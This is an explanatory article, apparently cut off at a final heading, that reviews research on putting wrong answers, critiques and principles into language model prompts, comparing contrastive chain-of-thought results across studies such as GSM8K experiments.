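# Learning from mistakes in context: prompting language models with flawed answers, critiques and principles

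## What does it mean to show a language model mistakes in its prompt?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using the text so far to compute how probable each possible next token is. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern those probabilities. A user can then adapt the model to a task without changing the weights by putting instructions or worked examples in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Researchers call this in-context learning. Its effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt.

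Most prompts with worked examples include only correct ones. Some researchers have added a wrong answer beside the right one, perhaps with a critique explaining what went wrong or a general principle drawn from the error. They hope the model will then avoid that error. Others have measured models repeating an error because it is in the prompt. Part of the disagreement arises because "showing a mistake" can refer to several quite different prompts.

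### Demonstrations and chain of thought

A demonstration is a solved example placed in the prompt before the question the model must answer. A zero-shot prompt contains no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt contains one, and a few-shot prompt contains several (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes* (Zhang, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual number between three and eight and credits the method to Brown and colleagues (2020). The user writes out a few questions, each followed by its answer, and then the new question without an answer. The model answers it by continuing the text.

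It is less clear what a model learns from the demonstrations. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones and found that performance on classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell across 12 models, including GPT-3. Performance depended more on whether the demonstrations showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format of an answer. Newer models have since replaced those 12, and picking a label is simpler than doing a calculation in several steps. Still, the result shows that a model can benefit from a demonstration without relying much on its answer being correct, which complicates any attempt to teach a model by marking some answers right and others wrong.

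For problems with several steps, researchers usually also write the reasoning into the demonstration, a method called chain-of-thought prompting that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022. *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Chia, Chen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a problem in which Leah had 32 chocolates, her sister had 42, and they ate 35. The question is how many are left. A plain demonstration gives only the answer, 39. A chain-of-thought demonstration first adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35. A model with such demonstrations in its prompt tends to write out its own steps before answering. In principle, chains of thought also make mistakes more instructive, because a wrong chain includes the particular step where the reasoning went wrong, which a wrong answer alone does not show.

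### The parts of a demonstration

*No Need for Explanations* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) uses a compact notation for these prompts: *q* is the question, *a* is the correct step-by-step answer, *w* is a wrong step-by-step answer, and *r* is the critique. The paper calls *r* a corrective rationale, because it identifies the errors in *w* and explains how to correct them. These symbols describe three kinds of demonstration.

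- (*q*, *a*) has only the question and the right answer. A prompt made entirely of these is a positive-only prompt.
- (*q*, *w*, *a*) puts a wrong answer before the right one. This is a contrastive demonstration.
- (*q*, *w*, *r*, *a*) adds the critique between the two answers.

Each of their prompts contains eight demonstrations followed by an instruction that varies with the task but not the format. The questions and right answers also stay the same, so a change in accuracy from (*q*, *a*) to (*q*, *w*, *a*) comes from adding the wrong answers, and a change from (*q*, *w*, *a*) to (*q*, *w*, *r*, *a*) comes from adding the critiques. Each added part also makes the prompt longer, which can itself affect accuracy, so Alazraki and colleagues also tested a positive-only prompt with fourteen demonstrations, about as long as the contrastive prompt with eight. On their mathematics problems, the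 prompts without critiques did better on average, although earlier work had mostly assumed that *w* is useful only with *r*.

The order of the parts in a demonstration varies between studies. Alazraki and colleagues end each demonstration with the right answer, while Chia and colleagues put the right reasoning before the wrong reasoning, so the last solution before the new question is faulty. This difference could matter if models tend to continue whatever they have just read.

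### One mistake in five formats

Alazraki and colleagues take one of their demonstrations from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic problems. A bag holds 20 caramel cookies, a box holds 4 bags, and each cookie has 20 calories. How many calories are in a box? The right answer is 1,600, and the wrong answer in the demonstration is 100. The table shows this mistake in five formats, with simplified wording. Alazraki and colleagues compare three of these formats; the other two, the negative example alone and the principle, are added here.

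| Format | Parts | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|---|
| Positive-only | (*q*, *a*) | The question. Correct answer: 20 × 4 = 80 cookies in a box; 80 × 20 = 1,600 calories. |
| Negative example alone | (*q*, *w*) | The question. Wrong answer: 20 × 20 = 400 calories in a bag; 400 ÷ 4 = 100 calories in a box. |
| Contrastive demonstration | (*q*, *w*, *a*) | The question, then the wrong answer (100) and the correct answer (1,600), each with its steps and its label. |
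| Contrastive demonstration with critique | (*q*, *w*, *r*, *a*) | As above, with this between the answers: "The last step divides by the number of bags. A box holds four bags, so it has four times the calories of one bag." |
| Principle | A rule, plus (*q*, *a*) | "When a whole consists of equal parts, multiply the amount in one part by the number of parts." The correct demonstrations follow. |

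The positive-only version is consistent with more than one method. Multiplying every number in the question also gives 1,600 (20 × 4 × 20), so the demonstration fits this crude rule as well as it fits sound reasoning, but the rule fails on problems that call for subtraction. Correct demonstrations can even lower accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered the inputs of demonstrations while keeping every answer correct for its altered input, and found that accuracy could fall substantially, most of all with smaller models and harder tasks. The quality of a positive-only baseline therefore varies, and a contrastive prompt may beat a poor baseline without beating a good one.

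A negative example alone rules out 100 and very little else. The prompt shows only the faulty procedure, and nothing in it leads to 1,600.

The contrastive demonstration supplies the missing answer, but its lesson is harder to extract than it seems, because the two solutions differ in their starting point as well as their arithmetic. The wrong solution starts from the calories in a bag, and the right one starts from the cookies in a box. The model has to infer that starting from the bag was fine (400 × 4 is also 1,600) and that only the division was wrong. The contrast also doesn't rule out the crude rule of multiplying everything and, if anything, favours it.

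A critique can settle such questions, but how it settles them depends on its writer's choices. GPT-4 wrote the critiques for Alazraki and colleagues, and their paper contains two versions for the cookie problem, both accurate, that teach slightly different things. In the illustration near the start, the advice is to multiply the calories in a bag by the number of bags, which fixes the wrong solution with a single change. In the appendix prompt, the advice is to multiply the 80 cookies in the box by the calories in each, which replaces the wrong solution's method with the one used in the correct solution.

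A principle states a lesson without the details of the problem it came from. Zhang and colleagues have the model compare its own wrong answer with the correct one and instruct it to find a general rule. One rule drawn from GSM8K problems is to keep each source of income and expense separate and total them accurately. The final prompt contains the rules and the original correct demonstrations but not the wrong answers, so the model has no faulty text to copy.

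### Which question, what label, whose error

A mistake in the prompt can belong to another question or to the very question being asked, and this distinction recurs throughout the literature. Suppose the cookie mistake appears in a demonstration and the model must then solve a problem about donuts. Copying the number 100 would be pointless, and at worst the model might carry over the habit of dividing. If the user instead asks the cookie question itself, with the faulty solution still above it, the model could copy 100 as its answer. Alazraki and colleagues test both cases. In their solving task, the model gets a new question, and all the mistakes in the prompt belong to other questions. In their editing task, the model also gets a wrong answer to the new question and must correct it. Every editing prompt they compare contains this wrong answer, so the scores measure what the demonstrations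 contribute, not whether the model would have done better without seeing the wrong answer.

The mistakes in an agent's context usually come from the task it is still working on. An agent is a system in which a language model acts by writing tool calls, which are short commands that other software executes. When a call fails, most agent software leaves the call and its error message in the context and has the model continue with the same task. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studies this situation in small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

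An error may also be labelled or unlabelled. Alazraki and colleagues write "Wrong answer" in front of theirs, and an agent's error message also marks a mistake, though less directly. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) study unlabelled errors in *Pigeonholing*. In one set-up, the user asks for help with a problem and includes an incorrect answer they believe is right. In the other, the conversation already contains incorrect answers from the assistant, and the user asks again. A model given the cookie question in either form would see 100 put forward as the answer, with no hint that it is wrong. To do well, it would have to find the error itself, whereas a model shown a labelled error only has to use the label.

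The last distinction is whether the mistakes are the model's own or someone else's. Alazraki and colleagues took wrong answers from older, weaker models. Chia and colleagues generated theirs with a program that shuffles the numbers and names in a correct chain of thought, which produces nonsense that a competent solver would hardly write. Zhang and colleagues sample 15 solutions to each example question from the model they want to improve and keep the wrong ones. Zhao and Yu (2026), in *The Value of Being Wrong*, also collect a model's own mistakes, on questions about images, and later show it the ones that resemble its likely mistake on a new image. The argument for using a model's own errors is that they recur, so past errors help predict future ones, whereas a shuffled chain of thought may show a mistake that the model would never have made.

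A model's "own" mistake can mean one it produced or one the context credits to it, and a mistake can fit one sense without the other. In their multiple-choice tests, Nam and colleagues pick a wrong option at random and write it into the assistant's earlier turn. The model never chose that option, but in the conversation it looks like part of the model's attempt history, the record of its earlier tries. Similarly, Gumaan makes the failed calls by altering correct ones in fixed ways, such as dropping a required argument, so that every model faces identical cases.

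Studies seldom vary these features one at a time. Those that find a benefit from mistakes have mostly used labelled errors on other questions, while Nam and colleagues use unmarked errors on the question being asked. Comparing them therefore cannot show whether the label or the choice of question makes the difference. Gumaan's case is useful because it combines an error on the same task with a clear statement that the call failed.

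### Two expectations

Showing a model mistakes might help because it can contrast them with correct answers. Chia and colleagues argue that an ordinary chain of thought gives a model no information about which faults to avoid, and that a wrong solution beside the right one supplies it. Both solutions answer the same question, so any difference between them may be what makes one right and the other wrong. Zhao and Yu make a similar case with a photograph of a concrete building that a model mistakes for brick. Including the photograph and its correct answer in the prompt gives the model evidence that concrete can have features it treats as signs of brick.

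Much of the inspiration for these prompts came from human learning. Chia and colleagues note that people learn from both good and bad examples, and Zhang and colleagues that people put lessons from their mistakes into words. Alazraki and colleagues cite psychological research on learning from errors and borrow the terms "implicit" and "explicit" learning for prompts without and with critiques. The analogy explains why researchers tried these prompts, but it isn't evidence that they work, because learning from a mistake changes a person, while putting a mistake in a model's prompt doesn't change its weights.

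The pessimistic expectation is that mistakes in a prompt will lead to more mistakes, because of how language models are trained. The survey *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024) explains that a language model learns the probability of the next token given the ones before. A model trained to continue text may well follow faulty text with more faults, or repeat a wrong answer already in its prompt. Gumaan cites earlier work which found that the more often a sentence appears in the context, the more likely a model is to produce it again. Error priming, as the term is used here, is the general effect in which an error in the context makes the same or a similar error more likely.

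Both expectations can be true of a single prompt. Gumaan treats a recorded failure as two influences that should oppose each other: the text of the failed call, which the model can copy, and the statement that the call failed, which should discourage copying. On that view, a labelled mistake helps only when the label discourages copying more than the text encourages it. The balance might easily differ between a wrong answer to a cookie problem shown before a question about donuts and a wrong answer the model has just given to the cookie problem itself.

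## Do wrong answers beside right ones beat right answers alone?

A contrastive demonstration can teach a model to avoid a fault only if the model's answers depend on whether the reasoning in the prompt is sound. A 2022 experiment suggests that they depend on this surprisingly little.

### Faulty reasoning without a warning

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the reasoning in chain-of-thought demonstrations by hand so that it no longer led to the answer. In the problem about Leah's chocolates, the correct calculation is 32 + 42 − 35 = 39. The rewritten solution starts with the 10 more chocolates that the sister has than Leah, adds the 35 they ate to get 45, and subtracts 6, a number that appears nowhere in the question, to get 39. Seven of the eight arithmetic demonstrations combine invalid steps with a correct final answer in this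 way, and the prompt doesn't warn the model about the steps.

Wang and colleagues tested text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. On 800 GSM8K problems, the model got 15.4% right with demonstrations that contained only answers, 48.5% with correct chains of thought and 39.5% with invalid ones. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that require combining several facts, the scores were 20.6, 45.2 and 39.4 in the same order, with partial credit for answers that overlapped with the correct one. They report that invalid chains kept over 80–90% of the performance of chain of thought, but that figure includes what the model could do without any reasoning in its demonstrations. The invalid chains kept about three quarters of the improvement over answer-only demonstrations.

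The model didn't copy the invalid reasoning in its demonstrations. When it reached the right answer, its own steps were nearly always valid. Of the 196 GSM8K problems it solved with only one kind of demonstration, valid or invalid, it solved 62 with the invalid kind.

The relevance and order of the reasoning in the demonstrations mattered more than its validity. When Wang and colleagues replaced the reasoning with steps about a different topic and different numbers, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 11.0%, below the score with plain answers. When they kept the material but scrambled its order, accuracy was 23.1%. They concluded that the model had mostly learned to reason before it saw the prompt, and that the demonstrations showed it what kind of text to write, namely ordered steps about the question. The demonstrations mattered less when a model already knew more about the task. Flan-PaLM, a Google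 model whose training had included chains of thought for both kinds of question, got 63.8% on GSM8K with correct reasoning, 64.4% with invalid reasoning and 64.5% with irrelevant reasoning.

These results allow two predictions about contrastive demonstrations. If labels let a model use the difference between sound and unsound reasoning, a wrong solution would add something that a correct one lacks. If a wrong solution helps only because it adds more step-by-step text about the question, another correct solution should do at least as well.

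### Five kinds of wrong solution

Starting from this puzzle, Chia and colleagues kept the correct reasoning in each demonstration and added a faulty version labelled "Wrong Explanation". In a preliminary study, they compared five kinds of fault, following the categories of Wang and colleagues, who divide a solution into its objects (numbers, equations and names) and the language around them. In four kinds, either the objects or the language are incoherent (in the wrong order) or irrelevant (unrelated to the question). The fifth is reasoning with logical mistakes. Each prompt had four demonstrations, and the model was an early version of GPT-3.5-Turbo. The table gives accuracy in percent.

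| Faulty solution added | What it looks like in the chocolate problem | GSM8K | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chain of thought) | – | 69.2 | 40.8 | 55.0 |
| Logical mistakes | The sister has 10 more; 10 + 35 = 45; 45 − 6 = 39 | 76.0 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Incoherent objects | Leah had 74 chocolates and her sister had 32; after eating 35, they had 42 left | 79.6 | 53.6 | 66.6 |
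| Incoherent language | They eat some chocolates before the solution introduces what each sister had | 78.8 | 52.8 | 65.8 |
| Irrelevant objects | The right method with other numbers: 19 + 31 − 29 = 21 | 79.8 | 48.8 | 64.3 |
| Irrelevant language | The right sums in a story about Patricia's hair | 80.2 | 49.6 | 64.9 |

Demonstrations with every kind of fault improved on ordinary chain of thought, but logical mistakes, the kind a model might actually make, helped least. This fits poorly with the idea that contrastive demonstrations work by showing a model which faults to avoid. GPT-3.5-Turbo was unlikely to answer a question about chocolates with a story about hair, yet seeing such an answer rejected helped it more than seeing a plausible error rejected. The ranking isn't firm, since the 8-point gap between logical mistakes and incoherent objects on Bamboogle amounts to ten questions. Still,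 nothing in the table suggests that realistic mistakes are especially useful.

It is also unclear which contrast the model is meant to learn from. Chia and colleagues print five faulty solutions to the chocolate problem, and four of them still end with 39, the right answer. Those four demonstrations pair a good explanation with a bad one but don't show a wrong answer. A shuffled solution might help because it differs from the correct one only in where the numbers appear, which makes the difference easy to find. But the solutions with irrelevant language did almost as well on average, and they share little with the correct solution except the arithmetic.

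### Making mistakes by shuffling

Writing faulty solutions by hand takes work for every new task, so Chia and colleagues make them from correct ones. They use software to find the names and quantities in a correct solution, then shuffle these and leave the surrounding words in place. This produces "incoherent objects", the type of error with the best average score.

In one example, James writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year. The correct solution is 3 × 2 = 6 pages, then 6 × 2 = 12 pages a week, then 12 × 52 = 624 pages a year. In the shuffled version, he writes each friend 12 × 52 = 624 pages a week, which makes 3 × 2 = 6 pages every week and 6 × 2 = 12 pages a year. All three multiplications are still correct, but their results are attached to the wrong quantities.

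Chia and colleagues tested these automatic demonstrations on five sets of arithmetic problems and two sets of factual questions, using at most 500 questions from each. The plain prompts in the table include demonstrations with answers but no reasoning.

| Dataset | Plain answers | Ordinary chain of thought | Contrastive chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 27.4 | 69.2 | 79.0 |
| AQuA | 29.5 | 53.5 | 57.5 |
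| GSM-Hard | 11.2 | 33.8 | 44.2 |
| SVAMP | 69.3 | 67.2 | 81.6 |
| ASDIV | 75.8 | 70.8 | 84.4 |
| Bamboogle | 12.0 | 40.8 | 56.8 |
| StrategyQA | 59.4 | 55.8 | 66.2 |

The contrastive prompts scored higher on all seven. The gain on AQuA is about ten questions out of 254 and could be chance, but the gain on GSM8K is 49 questions out of 500, which is hard to dismiss as chance. The advantage grew when Chia and colleagues used self-consistency, which samples several solutions to a question and takes the most common answer. With it, the contrastive prompts reached 86.2% on GSM8K, compared with 71.0% for ordinary chain of thought.

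### How good was the baseline?

On SVAMP, ASDIV and StrategyQA, ordinary chain of thought did worse than plain answers, so part of the contrastive gain may come from making up that loss. The gains on these three datasets are 14.4, 13.6 and 10.4 points over ordinary chain of thought, but only 12.3, 8.6 and 6.8 over plain answers.

Other researchers got much better results from GPT-3.5-Turbo without showing it any wrong answers. Yao (2024), in *Large Language Models are Contrastive Reasoners*, reports 81.0% on SVAMP with ordinary chain-of-thought demonstrations, almost the same as the 81.6% that Chia and colleagues got with contrastive ones. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success*, gave the model no demonstrations, only the instruction "Let's think step by step". It got 78.3% on GSM8K, 81.8% on SVAMP and 66.1% on StrategyQA, compared with 79.0%, 81.6%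 and 66.2% with Chia and colleagues' contrastive demonstrations.

Such comparisons between studies are rough, because OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and the researchers drew different samples of questions. On GSM8K, Yao's ordinary demonstrations reached only 71.1%, well below the contrastive prompts. But a single generic sentence, with no examples, matched the contrastive prompts on three datasets. If the wrong solutions had taught the model something about avoiding errors, we would expect it to do better with them than with no examples. A more modest explanation is that something about the four ordinary demonstrations, or the simplified format in which Chia and colleagues presented them, suited the model badly, and that adding the wrong solutions made up for it.

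The comparison also doesn't control for prompt length. Chia and colleagues' ordinary prompts contain four worked solutions, while their contrastive prompts contain eight, a right one and a wrong one for each question. They didn't test an ordinary prompt of the same length, such as one with eight correct demonstrations or two correct solutions to each of the four questions. This is a serious gap because Wang and colleagues found that relevant step-by-step text can help even when its reasoning is invalid. Alazraki and colleagues later tested a control of this kind, a prompt with fourteen correct demonstrations, but on other models.

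Liang and colleagues ran a somewhat different comparison, holding the number of solutions constant. For each new question, they retrieved similar cases from a collection of GPT-3.5-Turbo's earlier answers. One prompt included the two most similar correct solutions. The other included one correct and one wrong solution, with an instruction to learn from the first and avoid the mistakes in the second. The prompt with a wrong solution tied on three of the seven datasets and did worse on the other four, including by 1.4 points on GSM8K and 4.2 on SVAMP.

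So when there was room for only two examples, a correct one was at least as useful as a wrong one. The result is weaker evidence about contrast, because the right and wrong solutions answered different questions and the prompt never showed how to solve the problem the model had failed. Liang and colleagues also included this prompt as a baseline for their own method, so they had little reason to refine it. Their method finds a question that the model got wrong and puts a correct solution to a similar question in the prompt, without showing the mistake. With one such example beside an ordinary similar one, accuracy on GSM8K was 78.6%, compared with 71.7% for the prompt containing a wrong solution. However, two correct solutions chosen at random reached 77.7%, so most of that difference doesn't come from how the method uses mistakes.

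### Asking the model for a wrong answer

Yao tried a version that needs no demonstrations. The first prompt is the question followed by "Let's give a correct and a wrong answer", and the model writes both. The model then states the correct one in response to a second prompt. This avoids the artificial errors of shuffling, because the model generates the wrong answer itself.

Adding the contrastive instruction raised GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.9% to 88.8%, but most of that gain probably has nothing to do with wrong answers. Without the instruction, the model tended to state a number straight away, whereas with it, as Yao notes, the model also wrote out reasoning, especially on arithmetic problems. "Let's think step by step" is a fairer comparison because it asks for reasoning without mentioning wrong answers. It scored 90.9% on GSM8K and 70.1% on AQuA, compared with 62.2% on AQuA for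 the contrastive instruction.

The contrastive instruction did better on some tasks. GPT-4 scored 73.4% on StrategyQA with it and 69.8% with the step-by-step instruction, and its SVAMP score was one point higher with the contrastive instruction. But the contrastive instruction did very badly on tasks that require keeping track of a changing situation. In one, the model has to say whether a coin is still heads up after several people have each turned it over or left it alone. GPT-4 answered 98.6% of these questions correctly when thinking step by step and 33.2% when asked for a correct and a wrong answer.

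Yao also tested "Let's give a correct answer", which removes the request for a wrong answer and leaves the rest of the sentence nearly unchanged. This lowered GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K from 88.8% to 75.9%, which is the paper's best evidence that asking for a wrong answer helps. But the same change raised accuracy on AQuA from 62.2% to 71.7%. Yao attributes this to AQuA being multiple-choice, so that committing to one option already rules out the others.

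In the examples Yao prints, the model writes the correct answer first, so even on GSM8K the benefit can't come from comparing the right answer with a wrong one already on the page. Yao suggests that the model engages in "contrastive thinking" before it writes either answer. It could also be that people who give both a right and a wrong answer usually explain them, so the request simply leads the model to write a fuller solution.

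Yao also varied the order of the answers. If the comparison were useful, asking for the wrong answer first should help, because the model could then take it into account when giving the correct one. On AQuA this order did help, scoring 69.3% compared with 58.7% when the correct answer came first. On GSM8K it lowered the score from 89.7% to 86.1%, and on one of the other two arithmetic sets the order made no difference. The effect of having a wrong answer in context is therefore inconsistent even within one model and one kind of task.

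A model also can't always label its own answers correctly. Yao examined 120 problems that GPT-4 solved with this prompt and 120 that it failed. In 112 of the solved problems, the answer it labelled as wrong was wrong. In 23 of the failures, it produced the right answer but labelled it as wrong, and in 91 both answers were wrong. The person who writes a demonstration can check its labels in advance, but the labels a model generates here depend on its ability to solve the problem, so they are least reliable where help would be most useful.

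### A comparison with a formal check

A study of program verification comes closer to a direct test. Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025), in *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, asked models to find loop invariants. A loop in a program repeats instructions, and a loop invariant is a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every repetition. If *x* and *y* start out equal and each repetition adds 1 to both, then *x* = *y* is an invariant. Programmers need such statements to prove that a program does what it should. Software called a verifier checks whether a proposed invariant works, and if it fails, the verifier can often supply values that break it. The result doesn't depend on taste, as it can when a contrastive pair shows a preferred and a less preferred writing style.

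Akhond and colleagues compared three kinds of example. A positive example contains a problem and a working invariant, such as *x* = *y* for the loop above. A negative example contains the problem, a failed invariant such as *x* > *y*, and the reason it failed, which is that the verifier found a counterexample. A mixed example contains both invariants, which makes it a contrastive demonstration with a very short critique. The software picked examples whose problems had a similar structure to the new one. The models then wrote 50 candidates for each of 210 problems, and a problem counted as solved if at least one candidate passed the verifier.

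Positive examples did best. GPT-4o solved 76% of the problems with them, 71% with mixed examples and 34% with negative examples. Mistral Large, a model with 123 billion parameters, solved 73%, 68% and 23%. Without any examples the two models solved 40% and 21%, so for GPT-4o the negative examples were worse than nothing. (The paper's text gives 61% rather than 71% for GPT-4o with mixed examples, but either figure is below 76%.)

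The informative comparison is between positive and mixed examples, because the mixed prompts had everything the positive ones had plus a wrong answer and a reason. They were also longer, so any benefit from extra length would have favoured them. Yet they did slightly worse with both models. A difference of five points is about ten problems, too few to show that the wrong answers did harm, but there is no sign of a benefit.

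Part of the explanation may be that the positive examples matched the new problems so closely. In one case that Akhond and colleagues print, the new problem and the retrieved one are almost identical apart from the condition that must hold at the end. A wrong answer can add little when the prompt already contains a correct answer to a near-copy of the problem. The results might be different with examples that resemble the new problem only loosely, as in the experiments of Chia and colleagues, who used the same four demonstrations for a whole dataset.

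Negative examples have the opposite weakness, since each rules out only one of countless failed invariants. Akhond and colleagues illustrate this with a problem whose solution is that *x* lies between 1 and 101. The negative example in the prompt was "*x* ≤ 11 and *y* = 10 − *x*", and GPT-4o proposed "*x* ≤ 101 and *y* > 101 − *x*". They conclude that the model avoided the incorrect pattern without finding the correct one. But the proposal has much the same form as the failed example, with the numbers changed, which looks more like imitation than avoidance, though one case isn't enough to tell.

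### Newer models

GPT-3.5-Turbo and the first GPT-4 have long since been replaced, and it isn't obvious that results from them carry over to newer models. To find out, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, tested older and newer models from three families: GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters each, and Mistral 7B and Mistral Large. The models had to write 218 Python functions taken from real projects, and existing tests checked whether the code worked. For the contrastive prompts, they followed the method of Chia and colleagues, shuffling objects such as variables, function names and constants.

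The outcome depended on the model family. The newer GPT model gained less from elaborate prompts than the older one, and they sometimes lowered its accuracy. The Qwen models still benefited substantially from both ordinary examples and contrastive chain of thought. In the newer Mistral model, contrastive chain of thought kept its advantage, but asking for step-by-step reasoning helped less. Rudyk and colleagues conclude that users can't assume a prompting method will transfer from one model to the next, even within a family.

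However, Rudyk and colleagues' design doesn't isolate the effect of the wrong answers. The contrastive prompt contains two correct examples, two wrong explanations and an instruction to reason step by step. The chain-of-thought prompt has the instruction but no examples, and the few-shot prompt has two examples but not the instruction. No prompt combines correct examples with the instruction and leaves out the wrong explanations, so that combination could explain the gains with Qwen and Mistral. Even a clear result would be about somewhat dated models, since the study included only models whose training data ended before February 2024.

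None of the six is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. A limited search found no replication of contrastive chain of thought on such models, though one may exist. There is some reason to expect a smaller effect. Rudyk and colleagues cite earlier work on programming tasks in which o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, often did at least as well with a simple instruction as with a structured prompt. If demonstrations mainly show a model that it should write relevant steps in a sensible order, as Wang and colleagues argue, a model that already does so has less to gain from them, whether their solutions are right or wrong. A wrong answer could still help a reasoning model if it carries information the model lacks, such as an unusual convention in a particular task, but shuffling the numbers in a correct solution doesn't supply that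 kind of information.

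## Does explaining the mistake add anything?

Unlike most researchers who showed models mistakes, Chia and colleagues did not explain what was wrong with the answers. The others added a critique because, as Alazraki and colleagues note, they assumed a wrong answer is little help without one. This assumption is reasonable, since the wrong solution in the cookie problem differed from the right one in more than one way, and a critique could point to the difference that mattered.

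### Critiques in two earlier methods

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is a method in which a model answers a question, writes feedback on its own answer and uses the feedback to revise it. The model can repeat the last two steps several times, and its weights don't change. The prompt for each step contains examples. Those for feedback show an input, an output and feedback on that output, and those for revision also show an improved output. In one illustration, a program uses a loop to add the numbers from 1 to *n*. The feedback is that the loop is slow and should be replaced with the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which the revised program uses.

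Madaan and colleagues tested whether the feedback had to be specific. They compared feedback about a particular fault, such as a loop that repeats a calculation needlessly, with generic feedback, such as advice to make the code more efficient, and with no feedback. Specific feedback did best on all three tasks in this comparison, but by very different margins. When the model had to make programs faster, the score was 27.5 with specific feedback, 26.0 with generic feedback and 24.8 with none. When it had to rewrite a review to reverse its sentiment, the score was 43.2 with specific feedback and 31.2 with generic feedback, and the method failed completely with none.

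*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, uses critiques to make a model's answers less harmful. The researchers gave a model a request designed to provoke a harmful answer, then asked it to criticise its answer in light of a written principle and to rewrite the answer based on that criticism. Because the model sometimes wrote a revision in place of a critique, they added worked examples of both to the prompt. The revising happens entirely in context, although the researchers later trained a model on the revised answers.

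Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision without a critique. Small models' revisions were more harmful without the critique, but large models did about equally well either way. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were less harmful than its first answers.

The demonstrations in these methods include critiques of answers to other inputs, which show the model how to write a critique. The model then writes a new critique of the answer it is about to revise. Both research teams varied only the new critique, so their comparisons don't show whether critiques in the demonstrations help a model that is only answering a new question.

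### Leaving the critiques out

Alazraki and colleagues tested this by removing the critiques from otherwise identical prompts. Four of their seven models were the original and updated versions of Cohere's Command R and the larger Command R+. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere. The other models were Llama 3 70B, WizardLM and Amazon's Titan Text G1 Express, which was much weaker than the rest. The newest models date from August 2024, and none of the seven is a reasoning model.

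The problems came from four datasets. GSM8K and ASDIV contain fairly easy word problems. AQuA contains algebra problems like those in postgraduate admissions tests, and the researchers removed its multiple-choice options to make it harder. PRM800K contains competition mathematics, with solutions that people have marked step by step.

Each model had four tasks: solving a new problem, correcting a wrong answer, labelling a whole answer as right or wrong, and, on PRM800K only, labelling a single step. In the labelling tasks, the model wrote an explanation before the label. Each prompt ended with an instruction to apply what the model had learned, meant to discourage it from merely imitating the format of the demonstrations.

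This gives 91 combinations of model, dataset and task. In the preprint of their paper, Alazraki and colleagues report that contrastive prompts without critiques beat positive-only prompts in 85% of them and beat prompts with critiques in 88%. A lead of a tenth of a point counts as much in these percentages as a lead of ten points, so average scores are more informative. The table averages the scores they list for each model and dataset. The labelling scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both false alarms and missed cases.

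| Task | Eight correct demonstrations | Fourteen correct demonstrations | Eight contrastive, no critiques | Eight contrastive, with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a new problem | 55.1 | 55.7 | 56.7 | 54.8 |
| Editing a wrong answer | 35.3 | 35.5 | 39.7 | 37.5 |
| Labelling an answer | 59.0 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 58.3 |
| Labelling a step | 45.8 | 45.3 | 49.5 | 49.0 |

The most common use of a prompt is to solve new problems. On this task, the contrastive prompt without critiques was only 1.6 points better than the positive-only prompt and 1.9 points better than the prompt with critiques, so adding critiques cancelled the small benefit of including wrong answers. Leaving out critiques helped by a similar amount in editing (2.2 points) and by much more in labelling whole answers (6.2 points).

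The labelling gains over positive-only prompts partly reflect an unequal comparison, because the model has to decide which answers are wrong, but a positive-only prompt never shows it an answer marked as wrong. Command R+ scored 16.1 on labelling PRM800K answers with a positive-only prompt, far below random guessing, and 59.5 when wrong answers were added. The low score suggests that the model gave nearly every answer the same label, and that adding wrong answers mainly changed how often it used each label. On the same task, adding wrong answers lowered Llama 3's score from 31.7 to 19.2 and Titan's from 67.2 to 45.7.

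### Exceptions

The gain in solving new problems also varied widely between models, which the average does not show. On GSM8K, the two versions of Command R+ gained 10.2 and 10.7 points from contrastive demonstrations without critiques, while the other five models gained less than one point on average. On ASDIV, the models did not gain on average.

The original Command R did worse on three of the four datasets when its prompt included wrong answers. Its accuracy fell from 77.6% to 70.1% on ASDIV, from 63.1% to 60.5% on GSM8K and from 21.9% to 19.1% on AQuA. Adding critiques lowered all three scores further, most clearly on GSM8K, where accuracy dropped to 56.7%. But when the model had to edit wrong GSM8K answers, contrastive demonstrations without critiques raised its accuracy from 17.2% to 31.1%. It could evidently make some use of the mistakes, but only when its task was to correct one.

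An update to Command R a few months later partly fixed the problem. The updated model solved 84.5% of the ASDIV problems with positive-only demonstrations and 84.8% with contrastive ones, but only 80.9% with critiques.

All seven models did worse on average at solving problems when the prompt included critiques, but the size of the effect varied. Scores fell by an average of 2.7 points for the four Command models and 0.7 points for the other three. Llama 3 and WizardLM, the strongest models in the study, did slightly better with critiques on ASDIV. Critiques may therefore be a problem for the Command family in particular and make little difference to most other models.

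The choice of mistakes adds uncertainty. For each dataset, Alazraki and colleagues took the first eight complete wrong answers that an older model produced. They ran every prompt five times, which shows how much the output varies for the same prompt, but not how much the scores would change with different mistakes or critiques.

### Is it the mistakes or the extra text?

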